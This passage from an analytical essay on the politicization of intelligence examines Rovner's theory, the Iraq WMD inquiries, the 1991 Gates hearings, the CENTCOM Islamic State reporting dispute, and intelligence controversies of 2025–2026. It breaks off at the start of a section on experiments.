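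Rovner admits that Team B is also hard to fit into his own model. Ford faced a serious threat to his career, which should have produced direct politicization, yet he only gave the hardliners permission and then did not intervene. They pushed the estimate away from the policy he privately wanted, and in January 1977, with the election over, he again called publicly for arms control agreements. Rovner calls this politicization by omission. It could equally be seen as a president placating critics in his own party to the agencies' detriment, which is a different motive from wanting an estimate to show to the public. Rovner also concedes that he can't rule out another possible cause, the change of CIA director.

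### What so few cases can show

Cases with only one of Rovner's two conditions are needed to test whether politicization requires both. Both were absent in 1964 and both were present in 1967, 1969 and 1976, so a theory that only one of them matters would fit these four cases just as well. Nixon's first weeks in office come close to such a case, because opposition to missile defense was already strong and he hadn't yet committed himself. He ignored the agencies then, as the model predicts, but this period lasted barely two months. Rovner's third pair, the United States and Britain before the Iraq war, helps more because, by his account, one government had the commitment first and the other had the opposition first.

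Rovner also chose the cases because they were notorious. He describes them as almost all of the major American incidents in four decades. Studying them helps explain those incidents, but it doesn't show how often leaders with the same incentives leave estimates alone. Helms said the CIA made about sixty estimates in an average year, which would come to nearly 800 between 1964 and 1976. The selection also misses changes to estimates that no leader asked for. Rovner mentions that McCone rewrote the gloomy Vietnam estimate in 1963, for example, but doesn't count it as a case because the White House hadn't requested the rewrite.

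The most serious weakness is hindsight, since Rovner rated the two conditions himself, knowing the outcomes. In June 1964 Johnson twice said publicly that the future of all of Southeast Asia was at stake, but Rovner doesn't count this as a commitment because Johnson named no strategy. He does count Ford's tougher language and postponed talks in 1976, even though he thinks Ford wasn't sincere. Both decisions are defensible, but a reader who didn't know the outcomes might well have decided both the other way.

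The method of agreement adds a further problem, because the two Soviet cases share more than domestic politics. In both, the agencies had recently underestimated Soviet missile numbers, which also gave officials an honest reason to challenge the agencies. The cases differ in how officials did so. Laird asked Helms to delete a judgment because it contradicted a public position, and offered no new evidence against it.

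Comparisons within a single presidency are more reliable because fewer things change at once. Johnson did not interfere with a secret memo in the same month that officials fought over a public number, and Ford refused an exercise in 1975 that his administration allowed six months later. In a stronger test, researchers would first rate commitment and opposition without knowing what happened to the intelligence. Other researchers would then compare drafts with final texts for a random sample of those 800 estimates.

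## Official inquiries: Iraq and the finding of no pressure

In 2002 the American and British governments told their publics that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion of March 2003, and both countries set up inquiries into what had gone wrong. The inquiries found much bad analysis, but no analyst who admitted changing a judgment on Iraq under political pressure.

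### Tubes and trucks

The American case that Iraq had a nuclear program relied heavily on aluminum tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong alloy, each 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in diameter. The tubes might be rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb, or casings for small artillery rockets.

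According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA wrote on April 10, 2001 that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The next day the Energy Department, home of the government's nuclear experts, published a more detailed analysis, which judged that they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. Within a month its analysts had identified such a weapon, an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had been making since at least 1989. The tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors for making these rockets had the same alloy, length and diameter as the new ones.

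Energy Department analysts also thought the tubes would make terrible centrifuges. One analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". The tubes' walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminum rotors, and Iraq already had a better carbon-fiber design.

The CIA did not change its position. It made a chart comparing the tubes with a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed decades earlier, and gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 millimeters. Energy Department analysts had repeatedly told the agency that the figure was 1 millimeter, and Zippe confirmed that his walls were no thicker than that. The chart also left out the rocket tubes. When committee staff asked why the CIA had tested the tubes without consulting the Energy Department, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said,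 "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

That is a frank admission of bias, but the bias wasn't necessarily political. The CIA had taken its position five months before the September 11 attacks, and well before the administration's campaign for war. Pressure in 2002 may have helped sustain the judgment, but it can't have created it.

The same is true of the claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon plants. From 2000 an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in such plants, and American analysts received 112 reports from his debriefings. The only American intelligence official who met him before the war found him badly hung over. A State Department analyst told the committee that without Curveball, analysts could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to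 buy parts for it.

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq "now can produce" biological agents in transportable plants. By October 2002 they were writing that it "has" such plants. A CIA analyst attributed the change to the reports on the mobile program. But some of the supposed corroboration was worthless. One source came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned in May 2002 that this source had made up some of his information, but the agencies still cited him in October.

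Senators requested a National Intelligence Estimate in September, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear program.

### The dissents in public

The secret estimate did record disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear program. Both the bureau and the Energy Department explained at length why the tubes were probably for rockets, but the department accepted, on other grounds, that the nuclear program had restarted.

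The phrase "most agencies" made the majority look stronger than it was. The four agencies that analyzed intelligence from every kind of source had split evenly over the tubes, with the CIA and DIA on one side and Energy and State on the other. The majority came from adding two agencies that mainly collected intelligence.

The public heard little of this dispute. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Five days later the *New York Times* quoted an administration official who claimed that the best experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge supported the CIA. Energy officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the vast majority of their experts disagreed with the CIA. George Tenet, the CIA director, testified that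 he hadn't known about the dispute until that month, almost a year and a half after it began.

On October 4 Tenet released an unclassified white paper with nearly the same key judgments as the estimate. It reported that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's own nuclear experts. The paper dropped many of the estimate's uses of "we judge" and "we assess", so opinions read as facts. It also omitted an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and added that Iraq might use germ weapons "against the U.S. Homeland".

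Rovner's test of whether a text hides inconvenient doubt fits this document well, although the officials involved offered innocent explanations. Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the region, had told the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name would go on the paper. Other officials said that publicizing the agencies' disagreement might give Iraq a cover story. Neither explanation accounts for the addition about the homeland, and the first is weak because the agencies' 1998 white paper kept words like "probably" and "apparently" while using "we" only once.

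Prime Minister Tony Blair had published a British dossier on September 24, a step that the Intelligence and Security Committee (2003) called unprecedented. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), which Sir John Chilcot chaired, officials had first planned a paper on Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. They narrowed it to Iraq even though they considered Iraq the least serious threat of the four. The dossier included a claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

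The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees on Britain's intelligence assessments, lent its reputation to the dossier by accepting ownership of it. The Iraq Inquiry found that the government had designed the dossier to "make the case" for urgent action.

### Four inquiries and their limits

The Senate committee reviewed more than 30,000 pages and interviewed over 200 people. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, repeatedly invited analysts to come forward, and his staff kept asking whether anyone had pressed them to change a judgment on Iraq's weapons. "Not a single analyst" said yes. The committee also found no evidence that Vice President Dick Cheney had used his five to eight visits to the CIA to pressure analysts.

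In 2005, President Bush's commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. But the commission concluded that the agencies had not made or changed any judgment in response to political pressure (quoted in OnTheIssues, 2005). It blamed a "pervasive conventional wisdom" that Saddam still had the weapons.

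In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004 that it had found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" (PBS 2004). But it thought the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". Chilcot agreed twelve years later that there was no evidence the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text, though he said in a statement printed by The Spectator that Blair had presented the judgments with a certainty that was "not justified". Chilcot had sat on Butler's committee, so the two verdicts aren't fully independent.

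Both American inquiries looked for pressure mainly in the agencies that would have felt it, and examined the leaders much less closely. The senators postponed the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence. Silberman and Robb wrote that they "were not authorized" to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence (quoted in Media Matters, 2006).

### Why nobody said yes

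The simplest explanation is that nobody had made the analysts change anything. Some testimony to this effect is convincing because it came from people with reason to complain. An Energy Department analyst said that nobody had influenced him and that the estimate adequately represented his department's dissent. A DIA officer had argued with Pentagon officials who suspected that Saddam was behind the September 11 attacks. He said their questions "forced us to be better analysts".

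But the inquiries also defined politicization narrowly. The Silberman-Robb report drew on the work of the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, and Slate's *The Big Idea* found his definition in a footnote: "alteration of analytical judgments under pressure to reach a particular conclusion". This definition excludes most bottom-up politicization, because an analyst who guesses which answer would be welcome and writes it in the first draft hasn't altered a judgment.

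A CIA veteran made a similar objection in Truthdig's *CIA Veteran*, saying that both American inquiries had basically asked analysts "whether their arms had been twisted". The veteran thought real politicization was more likely to consist of small, almost unconscious changes of wording by dozens of people, which Pillar's theory of accommodation also implies. Pillar had a part in the white paper, which gives him a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the whole system, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

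Indirect pressure, one of Rovner's categories, poses a further problem because a witness who received only signals can still say that nobody asked for anything. A senior DIA analyst told the committee that people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilians would welcome. He couldn't name an assessment on Iraq that had changed because of this, so the committee treated his evidence as showing no influence. That was fair to the Pentagon officials, but an analyst could hardly be expected to name papers that colleagues had decided not to write.

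Witnesses' answers also depended on the question. In 2002 the CIA's ombudsman interviewed about two dozen people about a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. About six mentioned pressure from the administration and several others implied it, usually complaining of repeated questioning. All of them denied that anyone had pushed their analysis to a position they weren't comfortable with. The ombudsman told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Republican senators replied that the agency trains its analysts to expect hard and repeated questions, especially about threats. Some staff comments supported this, describing the CIA's first answers as glib. But the committee didn't report whether officials had questioned welcome answers as hard as unwelcome ones.

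Analysts had good reasons to deny that they had been pressured. Roberts asked them at a closed hearing, with senior officials from the agencies in the room. One analyst, from the State Department's intelligence bureau, stood up and said he had been pressured, though over Cuba rather than Iraq. An under secretary had berated him for challenging a speech, and six months later asked for him to be taken off his subject. The analyst kept his job and said he hadn't changed his assessments. Analysts who resist pressure are the most likely to report it, because resisting reflects well on them. An analyst who gave in would have to admit breaking the profession's central rule.

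Colleagues could also see what happened to people who admitted mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a chemical weapons analyst who was in Iraq, pressed for a reassessment of the CIA's claims, and then had to leave the agency's weapons center. Carnegie called this politics, although the commission called it bad management. It seems to have happened after the invasion, too late to affect the 2002 estimate but early enough to make others careful about what they told investigators.

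The closest thing to an admission of political influence came from the Department of Energy. It accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, which is puzzling because its own experts had rejected the main evidence. Slate quotes someone within the department as explaining that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't restarting the program. This is only one remark, and others at the department may have sincerely found the remaining evidence persuasive. But it fits what Pillar would expect, with an agency dissenting on the technical question it could prove and going along on the larger one without any official having to ask.

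### The case for honest error

Jervis thought the analysts had been wrong for understandable reasons. Iraq had built chemical weapons, used them in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s. It was more plausible that Saddam was still hiding weapons than that he had got rid of them and was enduring sanctions anyway. Jervis also pointed out that the intelligence services of countries opposed to the war believed Iraq had weapons too, although they had no reason to please President Bush.

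Chilcot's findings support him. In his statement on publishing the Iraq Inquiry report, Chilcot described an "ingrained belief" among British officials and intelligence officers that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capability and could hide it from inspectors. The report traced that belief to 1991, before most of the politicians involved were making a case for war.

The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared sources and so did not confirm the claims independently. In March 2003, Washington learned that France had based its judgment that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger on the same forged documents the Americans had. The intelligence service of Germany, which also opposed the war, had been debriefing Curveball. Still, the shared sourcing supports Jervis's argument as much as it weakens it, since the French had no political motive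 to believe a forgery.

His argument better explains why analysts believed Iraq had the weapons than why they became so sure of it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared successive American assessments and concluded that the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. That conclusion is about right, because the administration was campaigning for war while analysts were absorbing new reports, so the timing fits both political pressure and new reports as explanations.

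Three Democrats on the Senate committee wrote that it was "no coincidence" that the errors in the estimate "all broke in one direction", and they thought this settled the question of pressure. But the errors weren't independent. Analysts who assume that Iraq is hiding weapons will mistake a shipment of tubes for centrifuge parts and a vaccine plant for a germ factory, so a single false premise can produce many errors that point the same way.

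Honest error is a less convincing explanation for the months after the estimate. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and visited the rocket factory, where they found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. They also heard that Iraq had ordered a protective coating on the new tubes, a detail American analysts had argued about, because many of the old ones had corroded outdoors. Yet American assessments continued to reject the inspectors' conclusions.

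Rovner (2015), in *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran*, blames this on the agencies' public role. Their leaders had helped to sell the war and couldn't reopen the question without embarrassment. He reports that some mid-level CIA officers badly wanted to reconsider the estimate, and that one of them was told, "It's about regime change." These officers had started from the same beliefs as everyone else and had changed their minds, and the reply one of them got had nothing to do with the evidence. That makes it less likely that the inspections were dismissed simply out of a firm belief in Iraqi concealment. If Rovner's account is accurate, it is better evidence of politicization than anything analysts told the inquiries about 2002.

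Rovner contrasts the Iraq case with the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, which analysts expected to stay secret and which has held up well. The contrast fits his theory, but the agencies also had much poorer information about Iraq, where inspectors had been absent for years.

### What an inquiry can establish

The inquiries were most reliable when they compared documents, because this did not depend on a witness's honesty or self-knowledge. Anyone can compare the secret estimate with the white paper and see which doubts the white paper left out. Chilcot could likewise compare the JIC's assessments with the government's public statements, which had conveyed more certainty than the assessments since late 2001.

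The investigators couldn't compare drafts with final versions, which would have revealed the most about pressure. In August 2002 two staff members from the Pentagon's policy office, who thought the CIA was missing links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, joined a meeting of analysts to revise a paper on the subject. Every analyst the Senate Intelligence Committee interviewed about the meeting found their attendance unusual. The committee asked for the draft, but Tenet refused to provide it, and the CIA said it had no clear record of who had changed what. The committee's finding that the visitors hadn't altered any analytical judgment therefore depends on the participants' accounts. Tenet also withheld the drafts of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, and the White House withheld the president's daily briefings.

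Silberman had more leverage. According to a publication of the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO 2014), he promised his fellow commissioners that he would resign if the government denied any of their requests, and he later invoked that promise.

The unanimous denials are fairly good evidence against a large group of analysts who knowingly wrote what they didn't believe, but weaker evidence against a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each such analyst had a 10 percent chance of admitting it and decided independently. The chance that all of them would deny it is about 12 percent for 20 analysts and 73 percent for three. Three could have been enough, since the CIA's first judgment on the tubes came largely from one centrifuge analyst, and its lead analyst on Iraqi germ weapons dismissed a colleague's doubts about the sources on the trucks. Analysts who didn't realize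 they had leaned toward the welcome answer would always have denied it, so the denials don't show whether any did.

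## Testimony and surveys: what analysts say about pressure, from 1991 to 2026

One after another, analysts told investigators that no one had pressed them into changing a judgment on Iraq's weapons. When senators asked about the Soviet Union in 1991, CIA officers who had worked on the same subjects in the same years flatly contradicted each other.

### The Gates hearings

In 1991, President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates to run the CIA. Gates had headed the agency's analysis under William Casey, a director with strong views on the Soviet threat, and former subordinates accused Gates of making the agency's work fit Casey's views. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991), the committee interviewed about 80 analysts and reviewed several hundred documents. It then called six analysts to testify,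 three on each side. Because the committee chose that even split, it doesn't indicate how opinion divided inside the agency.

Melvin Goodman, a former manager in the Office of Soviet Analysis, made the most detailed charges. Time quotes his testimony that Gates had "pandered to Casey's agenda". The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Official Says CIA Fabricated Some Iran Data* reported that Goodman had left the CIA in 1989 after policy disagreements with Gates, which is a reason to treat his charges with caution. But Harold Ford, who later wrote the CIA's history of the Vietnam estimates, also testified against Gates, and two analysts still at the agency sent affidavits accusing Gates.

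Jennifer Glaudemans, a former Soviet analyst, compared politicization to fog. She said it left almost no paper trail because analysts knew from Casey's and Gates's public statements what the two men believed, and censored themselves. Wayne Limberg, a former branch chief, recalled having to argue with analysts to get them to write a paper at all, because they were convinced that "Gates will never let it out". Richard Kerr, then the acting CIA director, replied that fog wasn't evidence. He said that politicization required a deliberate effort to change analysts' conclusions, and that nobody had ever told him to change one. He and Glaudemans could therefore have agreed on what happened but not on whether it was politicization. In Rovner's terms, what she described was indirect politicization if Gates meant to send a signal, and bottom-up politicization if he didn't.

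Gates said he used to ask analysts whether anyone had distorted their work. They almost always said no, but said they had heard of it happening "in the next branch over". He thought this perception came largely from analysts whose drafts he had rejected. His story fits that explanation, but it would also fit if analysts were quicker to notice colleagues giving in to pressure than to notice themselves doing so.

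Gates's defenders thought the Soviet office had needed correcting. Graham Fuller, a former national intelligence officer, testified that it took a "highly benign" view of Soviet aims in the Third World. Kay Oliver, who worked in the office, objected that Goodman's warning signs focused almost entirely on senior managers, when analysts can also slant their work to offset a policy they dislike. Kerr said he wouldn't have known how to slant a paper to please policymakers, because they disagreed with each other.

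Gates's analysts could read his 1986 speech and easily guess his opinions. In it he said that Soviet targets included the Panama Canal, Middle Eastern oil and southern Africa's minerals. The speech wasn't an intelligence assessment, and he admitted to the senators that no specific intelligence reporting supported this claim and confessed to "a certain poetic license".

### A paper on the shooting of the pope

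One of Goodman's charges is easier to check than the rest because it concerns a single document. In May 1981 a gunman wounded Pope John Paul II. Two years later, a CIA study concluded that the Soviet Union wasn't behind the attack. By 1985 Casey thought it was, and the agency assigned analysts to make the best case for Soviet involvement from all available evidence, including circumstantial evidence.

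That can be useful if readers know what kind of paper they are reading. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the Soviet office, recalled helping to write a preface that explained it, but the preface was missing when the paper went to President Reagan. A cover memo signed by Gates called the paper the CIA's "first comprehensive examination" of the question, despite the 1983 study, and said the agency could present its findings "with some confidence". MacEachin had meanwhile asked another analyst for a critique and sent it to Gates, apparently unaware that the paper had already gone out.

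Goodman accused Gates of removing the paper's preface, rewriting its main conclusions and writing the misleading memo. Goodman hadn't worked on the paper, and those who had worked on it contradicted him in sworn statements. They said that they had dropped the preface themselves, that one of them, Lance Haus, had written the memo, and that Gates had seemed "agnostic" and had only softened their text. They had their own work to defend, but they also took the blame for its worst features, which makes them more believable on this point.

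Goodman was right that something was wrong with the paper, though probably wrong about who was responsible. An internal review ordered by Gates found nobody at the working level, apart from the two main authors, who agreed with its thrust. The reviewers thought that analysts' perception of a bias among senior managers might have skewed the paper's judgments, even if the managers hadn't directed them. Gates conceded to the senators that his memo should have mentioned other explanations. The principal author swore that nobody had told her what to conclude, but a one-sided paper still reached the president as the CIA's considered view. This happened mainly because of the instruction to argue only one side, and partly because the preface was lost.

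The committee voted 11–4 to recommend Gates. Fifteen years later, in *Has Gates learned his lesson?*, Glaudemans wrote that the senators had called her because of what she knew about a different document, a May 1985 estimate on Iran. Officials had used that estimate to justify the secret arms sales that became the Iran-Contra scandal.

### Central Command and Islamic State

In 2014 the militant group Islamic State overran much of northern and western Iraq, and the United States went back to war there. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, ran the campaign and reported on its progress, much as MACV had in Vietnam. Some Central Command analysts complained that their intelligence chiefs were persistently playing down or changing reports that questioned the campaign's success, according to BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*.

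Two surveys suggest that many colleagues shared the complaint, though they measured different things. In a 2015 survey that The Intercept cites from the RAND study, over 65 percent of respondents at the command believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted despite the evidence. But the possible causes included politicization, editorial disagreement and a mismatch with the existing analytic line, so an analyst who had lost an ordinary argument with an editor could truthfully say yes. The Washington Times (2017) reported that half of the analysts surveyed in the Defense Department's investigation believed the command had distorted intelligence. That is closer to the accusation, but an analyst could believe it based only on what others had said.

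The Defense Department's inspector general assigned 30 people to the case, and they conducted 152 interviews, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The inspector general's office told Congress that it had not substantiated the charge that anyone falsified intelligence and had found no systematic or intentional distortion by senior leaders. It did find a "troubling and widespread perception" of distortion, which it linked to bad management. Air University lists poor communication and guidance, too little feedback, and confusion over the status of Defense Intelligence Agency analysts on loan to the command among the faults.

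A House Joint Task Force reached a harsher conclusion, finding that management changes from mid-2014 had led the command to issue intelligence inconsistent with the judgments of many of its senior career analysts. In a passage quoted by HSToday, it also found the command's reports "significantly more optimistic" than other agencies' reports and typically more optimistic than later events warranted. The task force had a motive to find fault, because Republicans controlled the House and the war was a Democratic president's. Still, its comparison with outside benchmarks is better evidence of a tilt than any opinion survey, because it doesn't depend on how the analysts felt about their bosses.

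The inspector general, the task force and the analysts could all be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts write 100 drafts, 50 gloomy and 50 hopeful. Reviewers send back 30 of the gloomy drafts with questions, and half of those become hopeful. They send back only 10 of the hopeful drafts, and half of those become gloomy. The command then publishes 60 hopeful reports and 40 gloomy ones. If the reviewers had a good reason for each query, an investigator looking for intentional distortion would find none. Anyone who compared the reports with other agencies' work would still see too much optimism. The 15 analysts whose gloomy drafts became hopeful would have a real grievance, and they could tell their colleagues about it.

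The inspector general's finding is therefore stronger evidence that the command's leaders had no scheme than that the reports were sound. The office concluded that the command's intelligence practices "could have, and should have, been better".

### Firings, clearances and retractions, 2025 and 2026

Complaints about President Trump's second administration concern punishment as much as editing. Curlee, the former CIA analyst, gives the fullest insider account, though she isn't a detached witness. Nawaz and Vela report that she was the first CIA officer to transition openly and keep serving, that the agency fired her early in Trump's second term, and that she believes the administration targeted her because she is a transgender woman. But she was on the White House staff when the first major dispute began.

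That dispute concerned Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Days after the inauguration in January 2025, Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed the question to the National Intelligence Council, noticed that it matched almost word for word the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime deportation law. The council answered no. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, denounced the finding, and her chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it. He refused, and in May Gabbard fired him and his deputy.

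The attempt to change the council's assessment failed, and a punishment followed. This is hard to explain as ordinary quality control, because a manager who doubts an analysis can say which evidence the analysts misread. Gabbard's side has mainly charged instead that the analysts were the ones politicizing intelligence.

In June 2025 the president rejected the agencies' March judgment that Iran was not trying to build a nuclear weapon. Gabbard then said that people had taken the earlier assessment out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months. Her statement is compatible with the March judgment, which was about what Iran had decided rather than what it could do, but her emphasis had shifted toward the president's position. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage assessment contradicted him, and the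 administration later fired the agency's director. Curlee attributes the firing to the assessment. The order of events makes that plausible, but she is judging other people's motives here, whereas she handled the gang question herself.

The administration also revoked security clearances, which intelligence officers and many contractors need to do their jobs. By Curlee's count, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on his first day. They had signed a letter in 2020 saying that the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation, and Trump's supporters regard the letter as partisan interference. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked 37 more clearances, including that of a leading Russia specialist, citing the "politicization or weaponization of intelligence".

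On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them after reviewing hundreds from the previous decade, and internal reviewers led by Ratcliffe's deputy agreed that they fell short. The agency published redacted versions of three, which covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the threat to economic development from pandemic shortages of contraceptives. The contraceptives paper dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term.

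Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised Ratcliffe for "correcting the record", according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to a politically appointed board deciding which analysis was acceptable. IBTimes UK's *CIA Bias* noted that the board's members included former Republican congressmen and a former party chairman. Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) defended the paper on extremist women as strong analysis.

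In its announcement, the CIA didn't identify a false statement or an unsupported judgment in any of the three papers. It said that they departed from the expectation that analysts remain independent of any agenda. A paper on an unwelcome subject can still be accurate, and retracting it years later discourages analysts from writing about that subject. A choice of subject can reflect an agenda, though, and some readers will doubt that a spy agency needed to write about contraceptives. Outsiders can't check the other 16 papers. Even by the board's count the problem was limited, since 19 reports out of several hundred is at most about a tenth.

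Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, his housing finance regulator. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, thought the appointment suggested that the office now served a more political function. Within days Pulte had removed roughly 50 career and political staff, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

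On July 16 Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The White House released a mass of declassified intelligence to support this, though the agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". Curlee singles out a three-page CIA note which asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had decided in 2018 to defeat Trump. The note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela, released with it, had all of these. This is some of the best evidence in Curlee's account because readers can check it without trusting her. It shows that the White House published the claim more useful to it without the information needed to judge it, though not that the claim was false.

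The damage may also be slow to appear. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025 and has only recently resumed doing so for some. Their sources blame tensions between Gabbard's office and the CIA. This was a turf war more than politicization, but it left fewer reports in which one agency could record its disagreement with another.

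### Was the administration correcting earlier bias?

Ratcliffe told the cabinet in April 2025 that he was restructuring the CIA to eliminate "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past", as Just Security reported. His main example is the assessment, written in the last weeks of the Obama administration, that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump.

The CIA's 2025 review of that assessment found that the agencies had rushed it and had kept information from many of the people who would normally have seen it. Over senior analysts' objections, they had also included the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports that a former British intelligence officer had compiled for Trump's opponents. Rovner tells researchers to look for a hurried process that departs from normal methods, with leaders overruling specialists on a politically explosive source. These signs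 deserve the same weight here as in cases that implicate Trump or Johnson.

A flawed process can still produce a correct conclusion. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the same review affirmed that the analysts had adhered strongly to professional standards, and it did not repudiate the finding that Russia interfered. The reviewers worked for a director who was publicly denouncing the assessment, so the parts that didn't help him deserve extra weight. The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier endorsed the assessment, even though its Republican members, including Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, had strong political reasons to reject it.

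The administration can also point to a finding from Trump's first term. The IC Analytic Ombudsman, who handles complaints of bias across the agencies, reviewed their work on foreign threats to American elections and found altered methods and inconsistent definitions of terms such as "influence". If analysts of different countries used different definitions, that could explain some of the contrast between a guilty Russia and an innocent China. That would be a good reason to redo the comparison with one set of definitions, which the July release didn't do.

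Curlee accepts that the 2016 assessment had problems, but argues that a legitimate review did not need a press campaign, revoked clearances and a criminal investigation of John Brennan, the CIA director in 2016. Her argument is convincing on the remedy, since only new analysis can correct a flawed assessment. Betts's observation that each side accuses the other of politicization fits this dispute, but the administration's best evidence concerns how analysts produced one document in 2016, while its critics' concerns what happened to people afterward.

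### What the CIA's own survey can show

On July 10, 2026, Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. In a passage quoted by the blog Outside the Beltway, he wrote that the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objective analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump returned to office. The CIA hasn't published the results, but several people familiar with them described them to Harris. He could not establish how many of the thousands of eligible employees had responded.

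Because the survey was voluntary, the missing response count matters a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 employees are worried both before and after the change of president. Before the change, 30 percent of the worried employees and 15 percent of the rest respond, so worried employees account for 60 of the 180 responses. Afterward, they are angrier and 60 percent of them respond, while the rate among the rest stays the same, so they account for 120 of 240. Their share of the responses has risen from a third to a half, although nobody has changed their mind. Fear could have the opposite effect. If only 10 percent of the worried employees dared to respond after the change, they would account for 20 of 140 responses, and the agency would look healthier than before.

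According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), respondents cited Gabbard's revocation of clearances and a president who misrepresented intelligence to the public as reasons for their concern. Both could alarm analysts without changing any assessment. But Harris's sources also said that some comments described pressure to reach preferred outcomes, which is the politicization alleged. Results broken down by office would help distinguish general worry from direct pressure, because worry caused by the news should be fairly even across the agency, while direct pressure should be concentrated on subjects the White House cares about.

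Leaks also have a selection problem, since the people who describe a secret survey to a reporter choose which results to describe. Politicians are selective too. Jim Himes, a senior House Democrat whose party was preparing investigations at the time, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitated to write on controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He may well be right, but papers that were never written can't be leaked as evidence. Investigators would have to count how many papers the agencies produced on each subject before and after 2025, and then allow for changes in world events.

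Complaints of politicization also arose under earlier presidents, and they provide a rough baseline. Gentry told the RAND researchers that analysts in the Obama years left out subjects "because the results might displease superiors", and the Central Command surveys date from the same presidency. Leaders seem to have punished people more openly since 2025. The evidence for this doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because the administration announced much of the punishment itself.

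Former officers' memoirs can be franker than anything serving officers would tell an ombudsman, but they come late and often from people with a grievance. Curlee's account includes a story that no analyst told the Iraq inquiries. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and changed "minimal progress" to "progress" before a call with the president. He told her to print the result, and she did. She published the story 21 years later, when it could no longer harm her CIA career.

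## Experiments on judges who know what their audience wants

Curlee could report what her briefing looked like before the general edited it. When no earlier version exists, researchers can run an experiment to create a comparison.

### Liberal and conservative listeners

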